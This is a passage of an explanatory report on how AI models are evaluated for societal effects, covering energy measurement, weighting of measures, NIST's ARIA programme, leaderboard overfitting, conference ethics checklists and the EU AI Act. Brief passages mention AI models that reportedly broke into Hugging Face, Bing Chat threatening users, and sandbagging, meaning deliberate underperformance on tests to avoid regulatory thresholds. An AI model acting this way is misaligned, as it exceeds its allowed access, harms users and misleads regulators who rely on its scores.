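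Researchers also differ in what they count when estimating energy use. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and found that figures for one chatbot answer differed about a hundredfold. Google's measurement for a typical text request is 0.24 Wh, or 0.10 Wh for the active AI chips alone. After adjusting the estimates to cover the same equipment, Bahi puts a short answer at 0.34 Wh, a reasoning answer at 4.7 Wh and a coding-agent task at 150 Wh. The reasoning figure is less certain because nine of the ten estimates behind it come from one modelling study.

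Outsiders can measure the energy use of models they can download. The ML.ENERGY leaderboard, launched in July 2023, added DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT OSS in February 2026, according to The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026). For closed models, AI Energy Score has companies upload their own logs and vouch for them. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) calls on the leading companies to publish verifiable energy figures for each type of task. Until they do, energy ratings will be least reliable for the models that rank highest on capability.

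### How the weights decide the ranking

Putting measures side by side doesn't show which model is best overall unless one model is best on every measure. Suppose a buyer choosing between three models also cares about energy use and unequal performance, measured as the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-served languages.

| Model | Accuracy | Energy per answer | Gap between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
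| A | 90% | 4.0 Wh | 20 points |
| B | 86% | 1.9 Wh | 5 points |
| C | 80% | 0.5 Wh | 11 points |

By accuracy alone, model A ranks first, B second and C third. To combine the measures, the buyer rescales each one so that the worst of the three models gets 0 and the best gets 100. Model A then has 100 for accuracy and 0 for both energy and equality. B has 60 for accuracy, 60 for energy and 100 for equality. C has 0 for accuracy, 100 for energy and 60 for equality. The final score is a weighted average of the three.

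| Weight on accuracy, energy, equality | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 100 | 60 | 0 | A, B, C |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 60 | 68 | 32 | B, A, C |
| One third each | 33 | 73 | 53 | B, C, A |
| 20%, 70%, 10% | 20 | 64 | 76 | C, B, A |

Any of the three can rank first, depending on the weights given to accuracy, energy and equality. If energy and equality share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A when the weight on accuracy drops below two thirds. The measurements don't determine which weights the buyer should choose.

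The rescaling method also matters. Suppose someone adds model D, which is 85% accurate, uses 40 Wh per answer and has a gap of 15 points. Because D uses so much more energy than the other three, A's energy score rises from 0 to 91 and B's from 60 to 96. With weights of 60%, 20% and 20%, A now scores 78 and B 75, so A wins even though neither model has changed.

Comparing every model with a fixed reference prevents this. *Energy Efficiency Considerations for Popular AI Benchmarks* (2023) gives the reference a score of 1 on every measure, so a model with 20% higher accuracy scores 1.2 on accuracy. Experts would choose the reference and the weight of each measure for each application, much as they do for the European Union's energy labels.

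A weighted average also lets a good result on one measure make up for a bad result on another. Saving electricity doesn't help someone whose language the model handles badly. A buyer who considers a 20-point gap unacceptable should set a limit, such as 15 points, and rank only the models that meet it. This rules out A, however accurate it is. Limits suit harms that nobody should have to accept in exchange for a better product. The buyer can still use weights for drawbacks that people are willing to trade off.

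### Weighting test items by what workers want

Haupt and colleagues tried to base social value on evidence about what people want. They derived a formula for the best weights and audited OLMES, a collection of standard tests that includes MMLU and HellaSwag. They took their values from a survey in which 1,500 workers rated work tasks from 1 to 5 on how much they wanted AI to automate them and, separately, on how much human involvement they wanted to keep.

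They grouped these tasks into 24 kinds of mental work, such as scheduling or interpreting information for others. A language model, whose judgements people had checked, then picked the five kinds most relevant to each test item. The item's value for automation is

$$w = s_1 + \frac{s_2}{2} + \frac{s_3}{3} + \frac{s_4}{4} + \frac{s_5}{5}$$

where each *s* is the share of tasks in that kind of work with a strong wish for automation, starting with the most relevant kind. If the shares are 40%, 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, the value is 0.74 before rescaling. Haupt and colleagues calculated a second value in the same way from the ratings of human involvement. They treat it as a measure of how much workers want AI to help people do the work, or augmentation.

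An item is on the welfare frontier if no other item beats it on one of these values while at least matching it on the other. Of the 317 items compared, eight were on the frontier. All eight came from general-knowledge tests, and none were among the 52 mathematics items. By contrast, most of the popular benchmarks in developers' 2025 announcements tested mathematics at least in part. Only 6% of the weight in the automation ratings fell on kinds of work where workers welcomed both automation and augmentation, while 27% to 29% fell on kinds where they wanted little or no AI.

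Mathematics tests may still be useful. The audit rates the work that an item resembles, but practising mathematics might also make a model better at work that looks different. The measure of augmentation is also doubtful, because a worker who wants people to stay involved may not want help from AI. The evidence that mathematics items rank lower is much weaker for automation (*p* = 0.044) than for augmentation (*p* < 0.001), and Haupt and colleagues warn that related test items may make both results look stronger than they are.

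They also stress that workers' wishes are only part of welfare. The survey leaves out consumers, firms, students and scientists who use AI, as well as safety and long-run innovation. A patient may care more about a correct diagnosis than about which tasks a doctor would like to hand over. Different groups would produce different weights, so someone still has to decide whom to ask. The audit makes this decision visible, whereas a plain average treats every item as equally valuable without justification.

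### Tests written with the people affected

Evaluators can ask people what to test instead of reweighting existing questions. *Testing LLMs in a sandbox isn't responsible*, a 2025 conference abstract from Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign, urges researchers to design evaluations with civil society groups and experts who know how people use a model locally. Researchers can also conclude from such a study that nobody should use a language model for a task. A ranking can't easily show this, because some model always comes first even if none is good enough.

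People with direct experience may notice harms that standard tests miss. Wang and colleagues point out that many fairness tests check only whether a model treats every group identically, although the same error can hurt some people more than others. For example, labeling a photo of a person as a gorilla does more harm when the person belongs to a group that racists have long insulted this way. A test that penalizes vulgar words can also lead developers to suppress slurs that a group has reclaimed.

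The abstract's examples are tests of voting information, journalism and legal analysis, all led by experts in those fields. An election official knows the rules better than most voters, but a voter may know better which questions people ask, so consulting one does not replace consulting the other. People also disagree both within and between communities, as the example of image descriptions shows. Wang and colleagues recommend paying particular attention to groups that have long been ignored, but evaluators still have to choose which groups to invite and what to do when those groups disagree.

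The Brown abstract concedes that these methods might not scale or generalize. A test on voting rules in Arizona shows little about how well a model answers questions about voting in Kenya, so a developer that serves both places would need a test for each. The case for community tests is plausible, particularly for harms that outsiders don't recognize, but the abstract doesn't compare models improved with such tests to models improved without them.

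### ARIA and testing with real users

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a programme called ARIA to study how AI applications behave when people use them. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organizations submitted seven applications. Each of the three tasks stood in for a more serious risk. Asking about a television series without hearing spoilers represented the risk of leaking confidential information, planning a meal represented problems with personalization such as bias, and planning a trip represented confident false statements.

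NIST tested the applications in three ways. In model testing, it sent them a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make them break their rules. In field testing, people used them as an ordinary customer might. Seven annotators assessed 508 conversations, and the human testers also answered questionnaires.

ARIA combines these results into an index from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. NIST (2025) gives three examples.

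| | Trip planner (application A) | TV spoilers (application B) | Meal planner (application C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application and task. Within each column, the overall score is the highest of the three results, so the meal planner's 6.30 comes entirely from model testing, for which NIST lists just eight prompts. Its three results average 4.16. Using the maximum prevents good results in ordinary use from hiding a serious weakness, but the field test may then not affect the overall score at all.

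The annotators' judgements were uncertain as well. In the uncalibrated assessments, annotators gave 630 definite answers, and 185 of these (29%) were that an application had broken its rules, compared with 49 of 267 (18%) in the calibrated ones. These figures are not failure rates for ordinary users, because some testers were trying to cause failures.

The field test was more realistic than a benchmark but still partly artificial. Participants were told to suppose that they wanted to plan a meal, and were asked how likely they were to cook it. The test didn't establish whether anyone cooked the meal or became ill. In 2024, NIST planned field tests with several thousand people, some of them in control conditions, which could show more about a product's effects.

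NIST has since moved towards helping organizations run their own evaluations. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which it released as a draft in August, describes how to build an assessment around an organization's own objectives. In September, it published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. Tailored assessments can be more relevant than a general benchmark, but they let the organization decide what matters. An employer testing a recruitment tool might measure the time it saves and leave out its effect on rejected applicants.

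Such testing also takes a lot of skilled work. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a Singaporean pilot that tested whole applications, and concludes that human experts are critical at every stage. Language models can grade some of the results, but people have to design and calibrate that grading carefully.

### Effects that appear only after release

Small field tests will often miss rare harms. If a harm occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no case in *n* independent conversations is

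$$P(\text{no case}) = (1-p)^n$$

If a harm occurs once in 1,000 conversations, a test of 508 conversations has a 60% chance of missing it, and a test of 5,000 has less than a 1% chance. A product with a million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 cases daily, so monitoring after release can detect harms that no affordable trial would find. But the developer usually holds the records, and sharing them with outsiders could expose users' private conversations.

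Monitoring alone can't establish that a model caused a harm, because it has no comparison group. Randomized trials, such as those of AI tutors, include one, and a company could create one by releasing a feature to randomly chosen users first.

Trials work less well when one person's use of a model affects other people. Suppose 200 people apply for 100 jobs, and a researcher gives half of them an AI writing assistant. If 60 of those with the assistant get a job and 40 of those without it do, the trial shows a gain of 20 percentage points. But if all 200 people use it, there are still only 100 jobs. The trial correctly measures the advantage of having the assistant when other applicants don't, which may disappear when everyone has it.

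Researchers can partly solve this problem by randomizing whole towns or schools. That won't work for an effect such as a national decline in trust in the news, which may involve dozens of models, social media and politics. Before a release, a developer can test whether its model writes convincing false stories, but nobody can measure how much the model will change public trust. A rule that restricted only models proven to have such an effect would therefore never apply, and requiring developers to prove there will be no effect would block every model.

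### How more measures can make overfitting easier

Publishing many measures also gives developers more information about a hidden test. Allouah and Duchi studied how quickly this information makes the test unreliable. Blum and Hardt proposed announcing only clear new records, which can limit this problem when a test has a single score. There are many more records to announce when a test has several criteria, because a model that is mediocre overall can still set a record under some combination of weights.

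They calculated how many hidden test items an operator needs, in the worst case, to keep the best scores accurate after *k* submissions. With a fixed number of criteria, this number grows in proportion to log *k*. If the number of criteria is larger than some multiple of log *k*, it grows with √*k*. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles log *k* but multiplies √*k* by ten.

Allouah and Duchi then attacked stored copies of four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. They created thousands of combinations of two existing models, each sending every question to one model or the other at random. After seeing the published results, they built a final combination by majority vote among those that had done well. They compared a leaderboard that published only new records for the overall score with one that published a submission's results on every criterion unless an earlier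 submission had been at least as good on all of them and better on one. A "false winner" came first on the items used during the attack but not on items held back for checking.

| Benchmark | False winners, overall score only | False winners, several criteria |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |
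| Average | 48.5% | 95.2% |

None of the final combinations came first on the items held back. The attacks were deliberate and used up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. The criteria were tasks such as translation and reasoning, not measures of bias or privacy. However, the mathematics applies to any criteria that an operator estimates from a reused set of hidden items, so a suite of bias tests could have the same weakness. Energy use is less vulnerable because an evaluator can measure it again on new requests.

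Announcing only larger improvements reduces the problem. On HELM Capabilities, requiring improvements of at least half a percentage point cut the rate of false winners to 66.8% with several criteria and 8.4% with one score. Separate rankings for each criterion also reveal much less, in the worst case, than a leaderboard that lets readers choose any weights. That makes the leaderboard with adjustable weights the hardest to protect, although it best respects readers' different values.

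### Improving the measure without helping anyone

Developers can also improve a social measure without making anyone better off, even when the result holds on new test items. If a model is 90% accurate in English and 70% accurate in Yoruba, lowering its English accuracy to 75% cuts the gap from 20 points to 5. Wang and colleagues call this levelling down. Evaluators can discourage it by publishing accuracy for the worst-served language instead of the gap, because that figure rises only if the model improves for those speakers.

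Other measures have similar loopholes. A model that refuses every question about religion may produce few offensive answers, but it can't help a student writing about the Reformation. Pairing a test of harm with a test of usefulness closes that loophole, but it adds another criterion that developers can overfit.

A company can also publish every recommended measure and then ignore the results. The measures influence a release only if someone has decided beforehand what result would delay it or require changes. ARIA does not set such a standard. It is not a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, so a poor score does not by itself keep a product off the market.

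## Rules, institutions and professional rewards that could change evaluation

Conferences, funders and governments can attach consequences to evaluation by rejecting papers, withholding money or imposing fines. All three have tried to make researchers or developers consider societal effects more, and there is some evidence of how people responded.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring every paper to include a broader impact statement discussing the work's possible good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit. The penalty for a poor statement was unclear. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, point out that one official page ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its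 statement, while another allowed rejection on ethical grounds.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, examined all 1,898 papers that the conference published that year. The median statement had 138 words, and the shortest was just "Not applicable". About 10% of papers opted out in this way, ranging from 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning to 25% of those on theory. The official guidance allowed very theoretical papers to opt out, so doing so wasn't necessarily evasion. The longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, had 4,337 words and covered misuse, fairness and energy use.

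Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Synonyms of "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements and found that 24% discussed bias, 19% privacy, 10% the environment and 6% labour. In a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference, the great majority had spent less than two hours on their statement.

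The requirement got most authors to name some consequence of their work. But they usually wrote the statement after finishing the research, so it could do little to change that project.

### From a statement to a checklist

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced its separate statement on societal impact with a checklist that also covers reproducibility and research ethics. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss societal impact. Any discussion of harm now has to fit within the page limit. The organizers added a ninth page to make room for it, but authors can use that page for experiments.

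NeurIPS still uses the checklist. Under the current instructions, reproduced in *Lost in the Request* (2026), organizers reject any submission without a checklist and ask reviewers to treat the answers as one factor in their decision. They also tell reviewers that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about harm. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "No" to the question about positive and negative impacts and explains that it briefly discusses benefits but no harms, which is honest but doesn't inform readers about the harms.

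This puts the organizers in a difficult position. If a "no" costs nothing, authors can skip the work, and if it hurts a paper's chances, they have a reason to answer "yes" and cite whatever section looks relevant. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, found signs of both. They analysed 3,214 checklists from EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference that published the checklists of all accepted papers. Some authors who claimed to discuss risks cited a section on limitations that covered only technical problems. In the main track:

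- 53% of authors did not report discussing the potential risks of their work.
- 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were blank or had at most ten words.
- 15.5% of checklists contradicted themselves, for example by denying that the paper used any datasets or other research materials and then claiming to document them. (The paper's abstract gives 6%.)

Jinnath and Zhao treat the first figure as evidence that authors dismiss risks, which may be too harsh. They counted only 223 explanations for a "no" on that question among 1,809 main-track papers, so many of the other authors probably answered "not applicable". A short explanation can also be a good one. The contradictions are better evidence of carelessness because no careful author would produce them.

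Jinnath and Zhao describe an earlier study by Magnusson and colleagues, which found that papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. This may be because better papers document more, but the pattern still gives authors who notice it a reason to tick "yes". Jinnath and Zhao want the form to reject blank explanations and switch off questions that no longer apply. These changes would prevent the most obvious errors, but authors could still submit filler.

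### What authors change after an ethics flag

Reviewers at several conferences can also flag a paper for ethical concerns. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) tests whether flagging changes research, and does so more directly than any study of statements. Nishi and colleagues found 2,498 flagged submissions from 2022 to 2026 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes all its submissions and reviews. Of these, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They found later versions of 446 and compared the part that had raised the concern with the same part of the original submission.

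| What changed in the later version | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Changes in the last group included removing personal identifiers, obtaining participants' consent and adding safety tests. Nishi and colleagues also read 25 cases in full and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the paper was rejected. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, so reviewers at the next conference might not notice it.

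The 17% does not measure the flag's effect. Authors also improve papers that nobody has flagged, and in six of the 25 cases the practice in question was already in place. But the study misses authors who abandoned a project because of a flag, and it excludes accepted papers, whose authors may have had to make changes first. Whether a paper gets a flag depends partly on which reviewers it happens to get, so researchers could estimate the effect by comparing similar papers with and without flags.

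Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. This would remove the advantage of waiting for a new set of reviewers, but they report no trial of it. Only three of the 25 authors they invited agreed to an interview, and one of them described peer review as "really about an editorial process". If that view is common, conferences may have more influence over what people publish than over what they study. Conferences have even less influence over a company that announces a model in a blog post and never submits a paper.

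### Grant money as leverage

Funders can require a review of societal risks before research begins. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe a review board at Stanford University that had to complete its review before the university released grant money. Applicants identified their project's main risks to society and explained how they would reduce them, and a panel from fields including medicine, philosophy and computer science responded. For example, researchers building an AI system to keep students enrolled might realize that it could focus on the students who were easiest to retain, and plan a test for this.

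The board reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers surveyed afterwards, 58% said the board had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through the process again. These results are encouraging, but researchers may overstate the influence of a body they expect to deal with again, and the results include no comparison with similar projects that had no review.

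Funding requirements alone may not be enough to make researchers consider societal effects. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes a British trial in which nanoscience researchers had to list risks when they applied for a grant. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. Those who thought more broadly had brought in specialists from other disciplines, much as Stanford's panel did.

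Leading AI companies don't depend on university grants. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could instead tie the review to staff positions. A company could also tie it to computing time, which every team that trains models needs.

### Academic credit for studying evaluations

Researchers also need publications, and machine learning has traditionally rewarded papers that beat the best existing result. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track "Evaluations and Datasets" and widened its scope. A paper can now qualify by showing that an existing test fails, repeating someone else's evaluation or studying how people use a system, without presenting a better model. This gives academics a career reason to do such work.

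The track also requires anyone submitting a dataset to describe its limitations, possible biases and intended use in a standard machine-readable file. Submissions without this information will be flagged in review (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). Software can check that the file is complete but not whether the description is true. It is too early to know whether either change has improved evaluations, and neither requires authors to study social effects.

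### What disclosure laws require

Laws can apply to companies that never submit a paper. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, since August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and restrict a model's access to the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

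California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act are narrower. Both concern severe risks from the most advanced models and place their main duties on large developers.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Main duties on evaluation | Social dimensions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | In force and enforceable | Document test results, energy use and methods for detecting bias in training data | Environmental cost, part of bias |
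| EU, models with systemic risk | In force and enforceable | Also evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, and report serious incidents | None by name |
| EU, high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Check data for bias, and show accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Bias and unequal performance, in those uses |
| California | In force since January 2026 | Publish plans for catastrophic risks and summaries of risk assessments | None |
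| New York | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents | None |

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications and software that scores borrowers among the high-risk uses, where a biased model could most directly keep someone from getting a job or a loan. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai, gives the dates for these rules and reports that only eight EU member states had announced their national contact points by March 2026.

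The Act makes progress on energy by requiring developers to record a model's known or estimated consumption, though developers of open models without systemic risk are exempt. Developers must give this record to the EU's AI Office on request but don't have to publish it. A company could therefore comply and still score zero for environmental impact in the survey by Reuel and colleagues. Companies told interviewers that they feared bad publicity, so confidentiality may make them more willing to record accurate figures. But it also prevents customers from comparing models' energy use, and no company gains by using less electricity than its rivals.

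Companies can meet their duties by signing a voluntary code of practice or by showing compliance another way. The code includes a form for reporting the energy used in training. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and names four risks that developers must always assess: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Manipulation is a societal effect in the wider sense, but none of the four is among the seven dimensions. Developers may also have to consider large-scale threats to fundamental rights, which could include discrimination, but the code leaves this much more to their judgement.

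### Early signs from enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer who has represented model providers, says the earlier approach was very cooperative. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could reveal internal results that a company had decided not to publish.

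So far, the most visible enforcement has concerned safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents in November 2026. Public reporting had been haphazard before then. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, an Italian politician who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Casper and colleagues note that Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023.

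There is little evidence yet on whether the Act has improved evaluation of the seven dimensions. Reuel and colleagues found a brief improvement in reporting in the quarter of 2025 when the duties began. But that quarter included too few models to support a conclusion, and the improvement did not extend to energy, which the Act addresses most explicitly. Comparing what companies tell the AI Office with what they publish would give better evidence, but only the office can do this.

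The Commission may also lack the staff to examine many models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people. If they spend most of their time on cyberattacks and models that escape control, the law could add to the imbalance already visible in system cards.

The rules also affect large and small companies differently. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €3 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion, but €15 million, or 30% of turnover, for one with a turnover of €50 million. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, but a small company also has fewer people to write the required documents. California reduces this problem by placing its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but a small company's widely used model can then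 escape those duties.

### Benchmarks in the law itself

The AI Act also gives benchmark scores legal consequences. It presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission can also classify other models as posing systemic risk, partly on the basis of benchmarks.

Rules that attach extra duties to high benchmark scores can reverse the usual incentive. Developers want high scores to advertise their models, and Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. Under such rules, however, a developer whose model is near the threshold gains by scoring lower. Researchers have shown that they can make a model deliberately underperform on a test, which is called sandbagging. A company could more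 easily mislead regulators about a dangerous ability it has no wish to advertise than about coding ability, which it advertises to customers.

Rules can also keep a poor measure in use. Suppose a regulator required a minimum accuracy on BBQ as proof of low bias. Developers could meet this by improving their models' reasoning, and replacing the measure might then take years. SWE-bench Verified was discredited about 18 months after it became a new standard, whereas the AI Act's first high-risk rules will take effect more than three years after the Act was adopted in 2024.

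A law can avoid this by requiring developers to describe their tests and publish the results, without fixing a particular test or passing score. But developers would then have an incentive to choose tests that make their models look good. To counter this, a regulator could also ask for results on a few common measures and review that list every year. The Act gives its advisory bodies a role in developing benchmarks, so they could do this work.

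### Who pays outside evaluators

Ideally, outside evaluators would not depend on anyone whose models they test, but such independence is expensive and rare. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, Handshake AI ran and funded its own study of AI tutors, and researchers at Cohere led the study that criticized Arena, where Cohere's models compete. These arrangements give the evaluators or their employers a stake in the outcome, though they don't prove that the results are wrong. Evaluators have a reason to be lenient with a developer that might give them another contract and harsh with a competitor.

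Academic researchers are not always independent either. According to Ashurst and colleagues' figures, 39% of NeurIPS 2020 papers had at least one author with an industry affiliation. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla looked for financial ties to large technology companies among 267 computer science professors at four universities. They found ties for 125 and none for 23, and could not determine whether the other 119 had any. Casper and colleagues cite this as showing that a large majority had such ties. That is true of the professors whose history is known (84%), but the share of the whole group could be from 47% to 91%.

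Casper and colleagues also found undisclosed interests in the policy debate. An article that asked for strong evidence before governments regulate AI had 17 authors, five of whom had unlisted positions at for-profit companies. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded technology companies. The article later acknowledged that some authors had other affiliations but did not name them. Its argument has to be judged on its merits, but a minister reading it would want to know about these positions.

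Public funding can make evaluators less dependent on developers. A levy on developers can do the same if a separate body collects the money and chooses the evaluators, because a company then can't reward a favorable report with more work. Industry can still gain influence over that body. The EU's advisory forum on the AI Act has tried to guard against industry influence by electing two chairs, one from a civil society organization and one from a company. This ensures that both sides are heard but doesn't give them equal staff or expertise.

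### Access, legal protection and shared records

Evaluators also need permission to test. The black-box audit by Lau and colleagues can take thousands of unusual requests, which a company might mistake for an attack and respond to by suspending the researchers' account or threatening to sue. A safe harbour is a company's promise not to do either if researchers act in good faith and follow certain rules, such as protecting users' data. It gives researchers one less reason to avoid investigating, and especially to avoid publishing bad news.

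The EU's code of practice contains a limited safe harbour for models with systemic risk. Its signatories agree to give suitable outside evaluators free access and not to retaliate against those who respect the conditions. Because this access is for studying systemic risks, a researcher testing whether a model answers worse in Yoruba may not qualify. A safe harbour also doesn't help with effects that don't show up in a model's output, such as energy use in training.

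Reuel and colleagues call for shared infrastructure to combine third-party evaluation results, which are now scattered across papers, websites and code repositories. Shared records would save evaluators from repeating one another's work and make it easier to notice when a developer hasn't reported results. Reuel and colleagues carried out their survey as part of the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study how evaluation is done and how to improve it. They released a dataset that lists each model's developer, year, region, openness and scores on the seven dimensions.

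Public comparison may also lead companies to disclose more. The average score in Stanford's transparency index rose after the first edition, although its fall in 2025 is hard to interpret.

The coalition also has conflicts of interest, because some members, including some who wrote the survey, had worked on models or evaluations that it covered. Reuel and colleagues disclosed this and applied the same scoring procedure to every document. People who know how to evaluate large models have often helped build one, so a ban on such ties would exclude many of the best-qualified evaluators.

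Shared records can't include what nobody has measured or disclosed. None of the laws in the table, for example, requires a developer to report the earnings of the people who label its data and screen content.
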